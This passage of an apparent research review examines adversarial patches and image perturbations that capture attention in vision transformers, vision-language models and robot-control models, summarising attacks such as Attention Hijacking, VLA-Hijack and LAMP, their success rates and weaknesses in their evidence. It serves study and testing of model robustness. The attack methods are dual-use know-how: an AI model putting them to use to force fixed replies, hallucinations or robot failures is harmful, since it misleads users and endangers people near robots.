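The attention objective helped most on ViT-B at the higher resolution, where it removed most of the accuracy that remained under the ordinary patch. It helped little on the two DeiT-B models, and the all-queries version slightly weakened the attack on the DeiT-B that takes smaller images. When the patch was in the centre of the image, both versions did worse than the ordinary patch on DeiT-B at 384 pixels.

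The ordinary patch alone caused most of the drop in accuracy, and part of the apparent benefit of targeting attention depends on how well the attacker searches. With the weaker search method, an ordinary patch left ViT-B at 384 pixels with 31.2% accuracy, and the class-token objective lowered this to 13.0%. The stronger search method lowered it almost as far, to 13.2%, without any attention objective. Testers who compare attacks should give each the same search effort, or they may mistake the effect of a better search for the effect of the attention objective.

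The three conditions also don't predict which trained model is easier to attack. The largest singular values are higher in DeiT-B than in ViT-B in all six layers that Lovisotto and colleagues compared, yet DeiT-B kept far more of its accuracy under attack. Large projections may make capture possible, but they are a poor measure of a particular model's vulnerability.

When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, adding the attention objective to the stronger search changed the success rate by less than 3 percentage points in either direction. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two objectives needed a different balance, or that their single target class was unusual. Another possible reason is that capture reduces the attention weight on evidence for the right answer, but a chosen wrong answer has to come from the information the patch's token passes on. If so, capture would be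 more useful for making a VLM fail than for making it produce a specific sentence.

All of these attacks assume white-box access. An earlier black-box method, which uses random search rather than gradients, reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 49.8% and DeiT-B's to 57.3%.

The evidence that attention moved is less complete than the evidence on accuracy. Lovisotto and colleagues show maps in which the patch's key draws a large share of the attention, but they chose heads in which the change was large. They also report successful attacks in which the last layer's map hardly changed. The maps show that capture can happen, but not how much of a model's attention a typical patch takes.

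### One token against an object detector

The clearest results come from DETR, a model that locates and names the objects in a picture. A convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels, first turns the image into a grid of tokens, and a transformer then processes them. The grid has at least 625 tokens, or 2,500 in the DC5 versions. Lovisotto and colleagues tried to make the detector miss the objects in 100 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They raised the score of one token's key in the transformer's first layer.

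The table gives the mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how completely and accurately a model finds objects. The patch measured 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image. The scores exclude detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the losses come from objects elsewhere in the image.

| DETR model | No patch | Ordinary patch | Both objectives | Attention objective only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
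| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| ResNet-50, DC5 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, DC5 | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 10.2 |

On the ResNet-101 model, the attention objective alone, which doesn't use the detector's output, cut the score from 54.4 to about 2. It was less effective on the models with the smaller ResNet-50 network. With patches of 56 or 48 pixels, it did no better than an ordinary patch on the plain ResNet-50 model, and with the 48-pixel patch it did worse on the DC5 version. Combining the attention objective with the ordinary patch's objective beat the ordinary patch for every model and patch size.

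Lovisotto and colleagues then replaced the targeted token with the same token from the clean image and left the rest of the attacked input unchanged. The ResNet-101 model's score rose from about 2 to 50.7, so nearly all the damage had passed through that one token. The same replacement raised the score only from 31.8 to 33.4 against the ordinary patch. Because the replacement changes the token's value as well as its key, the test cannot fully separate the effect of captured attention from that of harmful content.

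### Patch-Fool and the limits of attacking the weights directly

Fu and colleagues developed a similar attack at about the same time. They picked the patch that received the most attention in the clean image, altered its pixels without limiting the size of the change, and tried to raise its attention weights directly. On 2,500 ImageNet images, they compared DeiT models with ResNets, which are convolutional networks without attention.

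Targeting attention added little to this attack. With one altered patch and only the ordinary objective, DeiT-B still classified 22.1% of the images correctly. Adding the attention objective, with an adjustment for conflicts between the two, lowered this to 19.0%. Without the adjustment, adding it weakened the attack and left accuracy at 63.5%. The choice of patch also made little difference. Accuracy was 24.8% with a randomly chosen patch and 22.1% with the patch that drew the most attention.

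The small gain is consistent with the gradient problem, because this objective uses the weights after the softmax. Lovisotto and colleagues tested it with their own search method and a fixed patch position. ViT-B kept 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-B kept 52.9%, much more than with their ordinary patch. That comparison may be somewhat unfair to Patch-Fool, because its performance depended heavily on how Fu and colleagues combined the two objectives.

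Their results also show that large changes to a patch reduce accuracy more than faint ones. With unlimited changes to one patch, DeiT-S kept 6.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. When no pixel in the patch could change by more than 8/255, DeiT-S was the more accurate model, at 66.8% to ResNet-50's 51.2%. Results for a visible patch are therefore weak evidence of whether a faint perturbation can capture attention.

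### Attention that doesn't reach every token

These attacks work only if many queries can attend to the same key. Deformable attention, a design that needs less compute for large images, removes that condition. For each query, the model draws information from only a few positions in the image, for example four. It calculates both the positions and their weights from the query's own features, so an attacker cannot capture attention by moving a key towards the queries.

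Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) tested this on Deformable DETR in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*. An attack based on the two earlier methods did not effectively reduce the model's precision, even with larger patches. They attribute its resistance to queries that never attend to the targeted key and to selected positions that change with each query's features.

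The protection from sparse attention did not extend to attacks designed for it. Adversarial patches could shift the selected positions towards a chosen part of the image. In one version, one patch redirected the attention to a second patch, which contained the content that caused the error. Average precision fell to 0%, with patches covering less than 1% of the image. The evaluation used only 40 images, but a fall to zero is hard to explain by sampling error.

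The language models inside most VLMs use ordinary dot-product attention, though some limit how far a token can attend. In the sliding-window layers of Gemma-4, an adversarial token could capture attention only from queries that come soon after it, rather than from the whole question and answer.

### Evidence from the encoders and language models in VLMs

The attacks described so far all date from before 2025 and were tested on vision-only models. In a VLM, a token might capture attention in either the vision encoder or the language model.

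In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite test on the encoders of three VLMs. They altered an image so that the encoder would give less attention to a chosen object, then asked the VLM whether the object was there. They compared lowering the attention weights on the object, shrinking its value vectors, and doing both. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet images in which the model still reported the object. Without the attack, the model reported the object in every image.

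| Model | Attention only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.0 | 58.3 | 1.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 28.6 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 14.1 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

An attacker can therefore manipulate attention in these encoders and so change what the VLM reports. It is harder to judge how much attention matters relative to values, because the attack covered only the first layer of LLaVA-1.5's encoder but 24 layers in the other two. The main tests set no limit on perturbation size. With a limit of 20/255, the object remained detectable in 30.8% of images for BLIP-2 and 39.6% for InstructBLIP. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suspect that the softmax makes the attention gradients weaker than the value gradients, which agrees with the earlier measurements.

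The version of Attention-Fool that works best on classifiers may not transfer well to VLMs, because it targets the class token. LLaVA-1.5 passes the patch tokens to its language model instead. *VEAttack* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that disturbing a CLIP encoder's class token has less effect on the patch tokens. An attack on a VLM would more likely have to capture the patch tokens' queries.

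Two newer papers report that physical-looking changes draw a CLIP model's attention away from the object, but their evidence for capture is weaker. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) added a triangle of light to the image, which cut LLaVA-1.5's score from 68 to 24. In one example, the highlighted region of the heatmap moved from a banana to a cart wheel, and the model answered "bicycle". The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which regions influenced the output, so they don't show attention weights. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) used wrinkle-like distortions to lower the accuracy of four CLIP models by 32 to 54 percentage points and visualised attention afterwards. Neither result shows that one token captured the encoder's attention or that a shift in attention caused the errors.

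For the language model, the most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of visual sinks. In four recent VLMs, they gave eight randomly chosen image tokens the key of the text sink. Those tokens then received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image, compared with at most 9% when they were given a random key of the same length. The key's direction therefore mattered far more than its length. This matches the cluster explanation, since tokens with a key in that direction received most of the attention regardless of what they showed.

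The experiment edited the keys inside the model, so it doesn't show that an attacker could produce such keys by changing pixels. It also used only 20 images. Capturing attention may not be enough to override the question, since the natural sinks in these models accounted for only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output at the layer where they were strongest. An adversarial token would probably need both a key that attracts the queries and a value that changes the answer.

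## Testing whether a perturbed image makes the answer ignore the question or the picture

An attacker who controls only the pixels of an image may be able to make a VLM give the same reply to every question. A tester can check for this by asking questions that need different answers while keeping the altered image fixed. If the reply stays the same, the question no longer influences it.

An answer can also stop depending on the picture. A tester can check for this by keeping the text fixed and changing the picture, or by comparing the model's description with what the picture shows.

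### What one successful attack leaves open

A high success rate on the question used to build the attack is weak evidence that the model ignores questions. *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VMA, a white-box attack that makes a model produce a chosen text. It succeeded in about 90% of cases across four open models. The paper lists some of LLaVA's answers as evidence that an altered image keeps working when the question is reworded. Asked in two different ways who invented the World Wide Web, the model answered "Vint Cerf" both times, which is wrong but still answers the question. Asked who won the 2024 US presidential election, it answered "Joe Biden", which a model released in 2023 might well say about a clean image too.

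Loose scoring can also make an attack look more effective than it is. In another VMA test, the attack was meant to make a model do a different task from the one the user requested, and GPT-4o judged the replies. When the two tasks were image classification and captioning, GPT-4o counted 97.6% of Phi-3's replies as successes at a perturbation budget of 16/255, but it also counted 81.4% as successes when the image was not perturbed.

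The same issue arose in much older models. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) attacked two question-answering models that computed an attention map over the image and then chose from a fixed list of answers. The attack succeeded in all 100 hand-picked cases where the target answer was wrong but plausible. The attention moved in all three images for which the paper shows attention maps. In one, a model's attention shifted from a stop sign to a street sign, and the model reported a one-way sign.

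The question still limited what the attacker could achieve. When Xu and colleagues chose target answers of the wrong type, such as a number for a question about colour, the success rate fell to 7.8% on one model and 4.6% on the other. They also attacked a captioning model that first selects regions of the image and then describes each one. In one example, the attacked model still found the plates in the picture but labelled them all "a window on a building". So an attack can succeed without moving the model's focus, and even an attack that does move it may leave the question with some influence on the answer.

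*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) tests whether a single altered image can mislead a VLM under many different prompts. Simple attacks transferred poorly between prompts, and the paper's own method, CroPA, did significantly better. *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (2024) also tries to make one altered image work across prompts.

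### The same image with eleven questions

Wang, Liu and colleagues ran the main test of whether attention matters here, using an attack called Attention Hijacking. They altered images within a perturbation budget of 16/255 to make four open models give a fixed reply. The five target replies ranged from "None." to a polite 17-word refusal.

The experiment started with 100 harmless image-question pairs from the VLGuard dataset. It tested each altered image with its original question, five rewordings of that question and five irrelevant questions from other images. Exact-match scoring makes accidental successes unlikely.

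The table compares their attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that raises the probability of the target reply without an attention objective. It lists success rates in percent, averaged over the five replies.

| Model | PGD, same question | PGD, reworded | PGD, irrelevant | Attention Hijacking, same question | Attention Hijacking, reworded | Attention Hijacking, irrelevant |
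|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.2 | 52.0 | 23.8 | 98.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 92.8 | 34.1 | 3.5 | 97.8 | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 88.0 | 79.0 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 96.4 | 83.1 | 29.6 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 64.5 |

The difference is clearest in InternVL-2.5. Both attacks nearly always worked on the original question, but on irrelevant questions PGD succeeded only 3.5% of the time and Attention Hijacking 95.7%. In the other three models, about a third of the irrelevant questions still got a different reply. Results were similar on VQAv2, a general question-answering dataset, where success on irrelevant questions ranged from 59% to 87% for Attention Hijacking and from 4% to 25% for PGD.

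PGD scored low on Qwen2.5-VL partly because it seldom worked even on the original question. To correct roughly for this, we can divide each attack's success rate on irrelevant questions by its rate on the original question. The gap remains large after this correction, with PGD keeping 6% of its success and Attention Hijacking keeping 75%.

On all four models, VMA fit the original question better than PGD but transferred less well to irrelevant questions. On LLaVA-1.5, it succeeded with 98.8% of the original questions and 8.6% of the irrelevant ones. Improving an attack's success on one question can therefore make it more dependent on that question.

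The comparison was uneven because Attention Hijacking used three wordings of each question while altering the image, and the other attacks used one. In a separate test on InternVL-2.5 with one target reply, giving PGD extra wordings raised its success on irrelevant questions from 1.2% to 12.2%. Attention Hijacking reached 96.0% with a single wording, so the extra wordings explain little of the gap.

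Wang, Liu and colleagues did not compare their attack with CroPA, which was designed for this task. Their figures for the competing attacks also vary between comparisons. A momentum-based version of PGD succeeded on 0.4% of irrelevant questions in one comparison and 12.7% in another, although both appear to use the same setup.

All five target replies are also generic enough to follow almost any question, which avoids the difficulty that Xu and colleagues found. But the attack can produce replies that fit no question. In a further test on InternVL-2.5, the targets were lists of 20 to 100 unrelated words. Success on the original question stayed above 90% for lists of up to 60 words. Success rates fell for longer lists, especially with irrelevant questions.

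### What the attention term adds

Attention Hijacking has two objectives. The first raises the probability of the target reply, as PGD does. The second, an attention term, favours images that draw more attention than the question. For each token of the target reply, it computes the ratio of the attention given to the average image token to that given to the average question token. It penalises a head only while this ratio is below a set threshold. The term covers a random selection of heads in every layer.

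This ratio is per token and leaves out attention to earlier answer tokens, so an attack can meet the threshold while much of the attention goes to neither the image nor the question.

The table shows what happened when Wang, Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the attack. All results are for InternVL-2.5 with the target "Sorry, I cannot assist with it."

| Version of the attack | Same question | Reworded | Irrelevant |
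|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| No attention term | 100 | 90.7 | 14.0 |
| Ratio raised without a threshold | 97.0 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| Fixed difference instead of a ratio | 100 | 95.3 | 73.0 |
| All attention spread evenly over the image | 100 | 70.6 | 20.0 |

Without the attention term, success on irrelevant questions fell from 99.6% to 14.0%, while success on rewordings fell by only nine percentage points. A test that used only rewordings would have missed most of the term's effect. With the term at a thousandth of its usual weight, success on irrelevant questions was 23.4%, and at a hundredth it was 88.8%.

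The last row is harder to reconcile with the idea that less attention to text makes a reply less dependent on the question. Its objective is to give the text no attention, yet compared with the version that has no attention term, it did barely better on irrelevant questions and much worse on rewordings. One possible reason is that the objective also requires attention to be spread evenly over all image tokens, which may be too difficult with small pixel changes. The published comparison gives success rates but not the attention shares that each version achieved, so it is unclear whether this version failed to move the attention or moved it without making the reply less sensitive to the question.

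The other experiments also suggest that more capture isn't always better. Raising the threshold improved success up to a point and then reduced it, probably because the attention objective began to interfere with producing the target reply. Applying the term to a single shallow or middle layer generally worked better than applying it to a single late one. This fits the earlier finding that image tokens carry little usable information in the deepest layers.

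The attention patterns come from examples, mainly in layer 15 of InternVL-2.5 and for the first eight tokens of the reply. Under PGD, most heads still attended more to the text than the image, but a few middle-layer heads gradually shifted towards the image. As noted earlier, these heads continued to attend mainly to the image only when the attack carried over to a new question. Under Attention Hijacking, all the heads shown came to attend mainly to the image, and they still did with new questions.

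The PGD examples are more informative about the mechanism than the Attention Hijacking examples because PGD had no attention objective. Attention Hijacking directly optimises for image dominance, so finding it there confirms that the optimisation worked but adds little evidence about why the replies carried over. Counting how often the pattern appeared in successful and failed cases would provide much stronger evidence than selected maps.

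### Does attention to text limit the question's influence?

Wang, Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the attack. They split the vector from which the model predicts answer token $t$ into contributions from the image, the question and everything else:

$$h_t = h_t^{\text{img}} + h_t^{\text{txt}} + h_t^{\text{ctx}}$$

The first two contributions are sums of value vectors multiplied by attention weights. The margin $\Delta_t$ is the target token's lead in score over its closest competitor, so the model prefers the target token whenever $\Delta_t$ is positive. If the question changes from $q$ to $q'$, they argue that the change in the margin has a limit proportional to the attention share of the question tokens:

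$$|\Delta_t(x,q') - \Delta_t(x,q)| \le C\,A_{\text{txt}}$$

Here $x$ is the altered image and $C$ is a constant. If the answer token gives the question almost no attention, changing the question should have almost no effect.

The argument assumes local linearity, meaning that the margin changes roughly in proportion to small changes in $h_t$. This is plausible when a question is reworded, but much less so when a question about the warning on a cigarette packet is replaced by one about a child's facial expression. Yet the attention term made the most difference for irrelevant questions.

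The formula also doesn't specify which question $A_{\text{txt}}$ belongs to. If no value vector is longer than $B$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|h_t^{\text{txt}}(q') - h_t^{\text{txt}}(q)\| \le B\,\big(A_{\text{txt}}(q) + A_{\text{txt}}(q')\big)$$

The limit therefore depends on attention to the new question as well as the old one. The attack reduces attention to the question wordings used when altering the image, but the reduction may not hold for other questions. A tester should measure attention again with each new question.

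A more serious problem is that the argument treats the final vector as the output of a single attention operation. In a real model, dozens of layers contribute, and each also applies a non-linear network to the result. Even if the last layer gives the question no attention, the answer token may already contain information about the question from earlier layers. Applying the attention term in every layer reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the term covers only some of the heads.

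Question content can also reach the answer through other tokens. Kaduri and colleagues blocked the direct route from the image to the answer and found that image information still reached the answer through the question tokens. The question could take a similar indirect route through the formatting tokens that follow it or through earlier answer tokens. The argument depends on both $h_t^{\text{ctx}}$, which includes these tokens, and $h_t^{\text{img}}$ staying the same when the question changes. When the image comes first, the causal mask keeps question content out of the image tokens, but their attention weights can still change because a new question changes the answer token's query and the other scores in the softmax.

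The last step of the argument gives a minimum for the margin when the image-to-text ratio per token is at least $r$:

$$\Delta_t \ge (\alpha\,|I|\,r - \gamma\,|Q|)\,a_{\text{txt}} - \beta$$

Here $|I|$ and $|Q|$ are the numbers of image and question tokens, and $a_{\text{txt}}$ is the attention per question token. The constant $\alpha$ measures how strongly the image pushes towards the target, $\gamma$ measures how much the question can disturb it, and $\beta$ covers everything else. A large enough $r$ makes the bracket positive, but the margin is guaranteed to be positive only if the whole first term exceeds $\beta$. If $a_{\text{txt}}$ approaches 0, the guaranteed minimum approaches $-\beta$, so the bound no longer guarantees a positive margin.

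For example, with 576 image tokens, 40 question tokens and equal values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, the bracket is positive whenever $r$ is above 0.07. In the clean example used earlier to explain attention ratios, $r$ was about 0.10. The result therefore depends heavily on $\alpha$, the effect of what the image tokens pass on, as well as on how much attention they receive. Wang, Liu and colleagues did not estimate $\alpha$ or $\gamma$, so the argument is better read as a reason to try the attention term than as an explanation of why it works.

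### Image processing and other models

Smaller perturbations also worked on irrelevant questions in the single-target test on InternVL-2.5, with success rates of 73.6% at a budget of 4/255 and 92.8% at 8/255. Ordinary image processing weakened the full-strength attack but did not stop it. On irrelevant questions, success fell from 99.6% to 70.0% after added noise, 62.0% after JPEG compression, 70.4% after rotation and 74.0% after cropping. These four results average 69.1%, while the paper's reported average of 75.2% also includes the unprocessed images.

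All these attacks require white-box access to the target model. When Wang, Liu and colleagues made images using InternVL-2.5 and tested them on the other three models, their attack transferred only weakly, as did PGD and VMA. They suggest that an attention pattern built for one model may not work in another with a different encoder, connector or set of heads. Wang, Wang and colleagues also report that VMA transfers poorly between models. A claim that such an image hijacked a closed commercial model therefore needs a test on that model, because success on an open model is weak evidence.

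Wang, Liu and colleagues also used the attention term to make answers longer, an attack that raises the cost of running the model. They report that the term helped attacks on safety training carry over to new requests.

### When the text or a fixed reply overrides the picture

Reversing the ratio makes the attack favour text that draws attention away from the image. Here, Wang, Liu and colleagues left the image unchanged and added optimised vectors to the question. They then tested the altered question with its original image, similar generated images and unrelated photographs. The model gave the target reply for 98.0% of the unrelated photographs, compared with 91.0% without the attention term.

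The attention term therefore added only seven points, far less than in the image attack. This may be because question tokens often receive more attention per token than image tokens even in clean runs, so text can dominate with a smaller increase in attention. However, the added vectors don't correspond to real words, so a user couldn't type them into a chat window. *GhostPrompt* (2026) examines the more realistic case of a single adversarial text prompt paired with many images. Its attack must use real text tokens, which makes the optimisation harder.

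An altered image can also make the reply contradict the picture. In another test, Wang, Liu and colleagues used 100 photographs from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present. They used one question to alter each photograph so that the model would reply "No, there is nothing in the image", then asked five other questions about it and counted the wrong answers. The error rate was 22% for clean photographs, 39.6% for those altered with PGD and 95.6% for those altered with Attention Hijacking. Image tokens can therefore dominate attention even when the answer has almost nothing to do with what the photograph shows.

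### When the model's own words draw attention away

Attention can also shift to the answer as the model writes it. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) begins by examining this in clean runs. During a long description, a word or punctuation mark the model has already written may become a sink, which draws heavy attention from every later token. In LLaVA-1.5, up to 73.5% of these sinks were tokens with little meaning, such as commas and articles.

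Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how well each sentence of the descriptions matched the image, and found that the match became markedly worse after the sink appeared. They suggest that the sink holds a partial and sometimes misleading summary of the input, which the model relies on when generating later words. They trace this to training data in which answers begin with visible details and end with general remarks or guesses. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't show that the sink causes the decline, because both could occur when the model runs out of clear details to describe.

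Their attack alters the image to strengthen such a sink. It selects a token in the model's answer whose internal vector resembles the average of the input tokens, then increases that resemblance and makes later tokens attend to the selected token. The attack has no fixed target reply, and the answers stay fluent and about as long as before.

GPT-4 checked each sentence of the descriptions against human annotations of the image. The table gives the percentage of sentences with false content for perturbations with a budget of 8/255 and for random noise of the same nominal size.

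| Model | Clean image | Random noise | Sink-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9 | 60.9 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6 | 57.4 | 65.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1 | 58.7 | 64.6 |
| Shikra | 53.0 | 51.8 | 56.3 |

Under the attack, the rate was about 3 to 6.5 points higher than for clean images and about 4.5 to 7.7 points higher than for random noise. More than half of the sentences contained errors even without the attack, so it made an existing problem somewhat worse. At the smallest budget, 2/255, the attack's effect was hard to distinguish from that of random noise. For MiniGPT-4, random noise raised the rate by 5.2 points and the attack raised it by 3.3, while for Shikra both raised it by 3.1.

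A test for this kind of capture has to measure the shares of attention that go to the image, the question and the answer so far. The ratio of image to question attention could stay the same even as both shares shrink and the answer's share grows.

The evidence that sinks cause the extra errors is mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack against OPERA, a method that penalises this sink pattern while the model generates text. OPERA lowered LLaVA-1.5's error rate on clean images to 50.3%, but the attack still raised it to 55.9%, about the same increase as without OPERA. In MiniGPT-4, the attack raised the rate from 43.7% to 59.0%, which cancelled OPERA's benefit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that OPERA handles natural sinks but misses those created by an attack. The perturbation may also damage the model's reading of the image independently of sinks. The attack lowered accuracy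 by up to 7.7 points even on OK-VQA, a benchmark whose short answers contain few generated words that could become sinks.

Unlike the attacks that require an exact reply, this one often worked on other models too. Images made using LLaVA-1.5 raised Shikra's rate of false sentences by 10.9 points, more than any white-box attack in the study. Images made with open models also raised the share of false words by 3.4% for GPT-4o mini and 5.3% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, two older commercial models. The attack may transfer better because causing some additional error requires much less control than producing a chosen sentence. Outsiders can't check whether a sink formed in the commercial models, so we know only that their descriptions became less accurate.

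## Testing whether one patch or image suppresses the rest of what the model sees

A patch in one corner of a camera image might make a model overlook an object elsewhere, and an altered photograph might make it misread a clean one in the same prompt. Researchers have looked for these effects mainly in robots controlled by VLMs and in prompts with several images, and found large drops in performance in both. Showing that the untouched content lost its influence is harder, because a patch can also cause failure by covering something important or by looking like an object that the model then takes into account.

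### How a robot's instruction draws on the image

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that outputs robot movements. OpenVLA, an open model that most of these studies attack, takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the blue cube" and outputs seven numbers that set the arm's next movement. It repeats this with new images until the task ends. As in LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens come before the instruction, so the instruction tokens can attend to them.

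Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Robots Obey the Patch* that a few words largely determine the robot's action through the image regions they attend to. On a clean image, these would be regions such as the cube. Their attack, UPA-RFAS, includes an objective that moves those words' attention to a patch. They choose the words that attend most to the image in a clean run, which is only a proxy for a word's influence on the action.

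The objective compares how each chosen word's attention is distributed within the image in clean and patched runs. The rest of the image loses whatever share the patch gains, so the measure is well suited to detecting attention capture within an image. Like other within-image shares, it can't detect attention moving between the image and the instruction.

### Task success with a patch in view

Lu and colleagues tested the patch in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of ten tasks for a robot arm. The patch covered 5% of the image. They made one version using simulated scenes and another using recordings of real robots, but scored both in the simulator. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the four sets.

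| Model | No patch | Patch made from simulated scenes | Patch made from real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.3 | 5.8 | 40.3 |
| OpenVLA-oft | 97.0 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |

The attack used only OpenVLA's internal values, so the other rows measure transfer to unseen models. The two "oft" models are improved versions of OpenVLA. The patch transferred well to the one trained on all four task sets together and moderately to the one trained on each set separately. It had little effect on π0, which differs from OpenVLA in its architecture, training data and way of producing actions.

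A patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate only from 76.5% to 71.7%, so the computed pattern caused nearly all of the damage on that model. The published noise control covers only OpenVLA. Noise is unlikely to explain a closely related model's fall from 98.3% to 5.8%, but it might explain much of π0's six-point fall.

Removing the attention objective barely weakened the attack. In the test on OpenVLA-oft with the patch made from real recordings, task success was 61.5% with the objective and 62.5% without it, a difference of 4 attempts out of 400, which is well within chance. Removing the objective that pushes the image's internal features away from their clean values raised task success to 85.8%, even with the attention objective still in place. This suggests that the attack works mostly by changing features, although Lu and colleagues describe it as hijacking attention. They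 did not repeat the experiment for the transfer to OpenVLA-oft-w, where the patch was most effective.

There is less evidence from real robots. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times on a physical robot, and the patch made every attempt fail. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) tested one of the older attacks. Their robot put a yellow duck in a blue bowl in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. Neither study reports testing a plain patch on the physical robot.

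### Splitting attention with the real arm or suppressing it

Several earlier attacks on VLAs produced patches that looked like parts of a robot arm, although their objectives concerned only the robot's movements. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, suggest that a VLA must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. If it mistakes the patch for the arm, it plans from the wrong starting point.

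They illustrate this with attention maps. On a clean image, the model attends to both the target object and the arm. With a patch from UADA, an earlier attack that maximises the error in the predicted movement, the model splits its attention between the real arm and the patch. With their own patch, the model pays very little attention to the real arm, and the patch stands out. Their method uses attention from the last layer of the vision encoder, which in OpenVLA processes the image without the instruction. If the published maps come from the same layer, they show competition between parts of the image, not a shift in attention from the object to the patch by the words of the instruction.

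Fu, Jiang and colleagues made patches using a version of OpenVLA trained for one LIBERO task set, then tested them on three VLAs, with four versions of each. The table gives success rates, converted from their failure rates and averaged over each VLA's four versions.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 95 | 92 |
| Random noise | 68 | 93 | 90 |
| Picture of a robot arm | 50 | 90 | 90 |
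| UADA, best version | 3 | 82 | 87 |
| VLA-Hijack | 0 | 26 | 79 |

VLA-Hijack transferred much better to UniVLA than UADA did, but CronusVLA still completed 79% of its tasks. Results also varied between versions of UniVLA, with one failing every time and another failing in only 25% of attempts.

In a harder test with patches made from real recordings, VLA-Hijack caused an average failure rate of 64% across the twelve models. The earlier attacks caused failure rates of 18% to 21%, compared with 16% for random noise and 23% for the picture of an arm. This comparison may understate how strong the earlier attacks are. In what appears to be nearly the same test on OpenVLA, Lu and colleagues found that the best version of UADA reduced success to 0%, but Fu, Jiang and colleagues' figures imply that about 64% of tasks still succeeded. The difference is probably due to how each group ran the attack.

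The main evidence for suppression is an ablation by Fu, Jiang and colleagues. When they removed the suppression objective, the failure rate on UniVLA dropped to nearly the baseline level. They conclude that the real arm dominates the model's attention unless it is suppressed. But the objective pushes the features of every image location away from their clean values, with more weight on locations that receive more attention. Removing it also removes the damage to the features of the target object and the background, so the ablation cannot show that suppressing the arm caused the additional failures.

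Wang, Xu and Li checked this independently by comparing the vision encoder's features before and after each attack and measuring how closely each image token resembled typical robot tokens. UADA changed the features mainly at the patch, where it created what they call a "phantom robot". VLA-Hijack made the tokens at the real arm much less robot-like and also changed features across the whole image. These results support the distinction between adding a rival arm and suppressing the real one, and they show that VLA-Hijack's suppression extends beyond the arm.

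They then tested whether a patch must disturb the robot's features to work. They added a penalty to UADA for changing the tokens at the real arm, and as they strengthened the penalty, the attack weakened until it was no more effective than a noise patch. Damage to the robot's features may therefore be necessary for this attack, or any strong penalty may weaken it by leaving it less freedom. Applying the same penalty to an equally large area of background would help separate these explanations.

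Even if the explanation about the arm is right, the rest of the picture doesn't necessarily lose influence. If the model mistakes the patch for its arm, the real arm would lose influence, but the model could still locate the cube correctly and then plan a path to it from the wrong place.

### When some images in a prompt are altered

Many VLMs accept several images in one prompt, for example when a program sends all the pictures on a web page. An attacker may control only some of them. Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *LAMP*, using perturbations that work on any image and need no access to the target model. They computed the perturbations on an open model, Mantis-CLIP, with a budget of 12/255, and usually altered two images per prompt.

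Suppose a prompt contains three images and the first two are altered. The tokens of the clean third image can attend to the first two, so they can pick up altered content even though the third image's pixels are unchanged. LAMP includes a "contagious" objective that makes the tokens of clean images and text attend more to the altered images, which leaves less attention for everything else. The question and answer tokens can also attend to the altered images directly, which affects the answer without changing how the model represents the clean image.

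Clean images that come before the altered ones cannot be affected by them, so the order of the images matters. Ishmam and colleagues found that altering the first two images worked best, but altering the last two was only slightly less effective. Most of the attack's success therefore doesn't seem to depend on contaminating clean images, and the direct route through the text may be enough. But in prompts with only two images, the first two and the last two are the same, which would reduce any difference.

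Labels such as "image 1" can also make an attack depend on position, because an image's tokens can attend to the label before them and a perturbation might come to rely on a particular label. LAMP uses another objective to reduce this attention, so that the attack works wherever the image appears. The table gives Mantis-CLIP's percentage of wrong answers on three multi-image benchmarks, with and without these two objectives. It combines the published ablation with results from the appendix of the extended version of *LAMP* (2026).

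| Version of the attack | Mantis-Eval | NLVR2 | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 73.4 | 52.7 | 84.9 |
| No contagious objective | 70.3 | 49.3 | 82.6 |
| No label objective | 71.9 | 50.5 | 80.9 |
| Neither | 68.7 | 44.4 | 74.3 |

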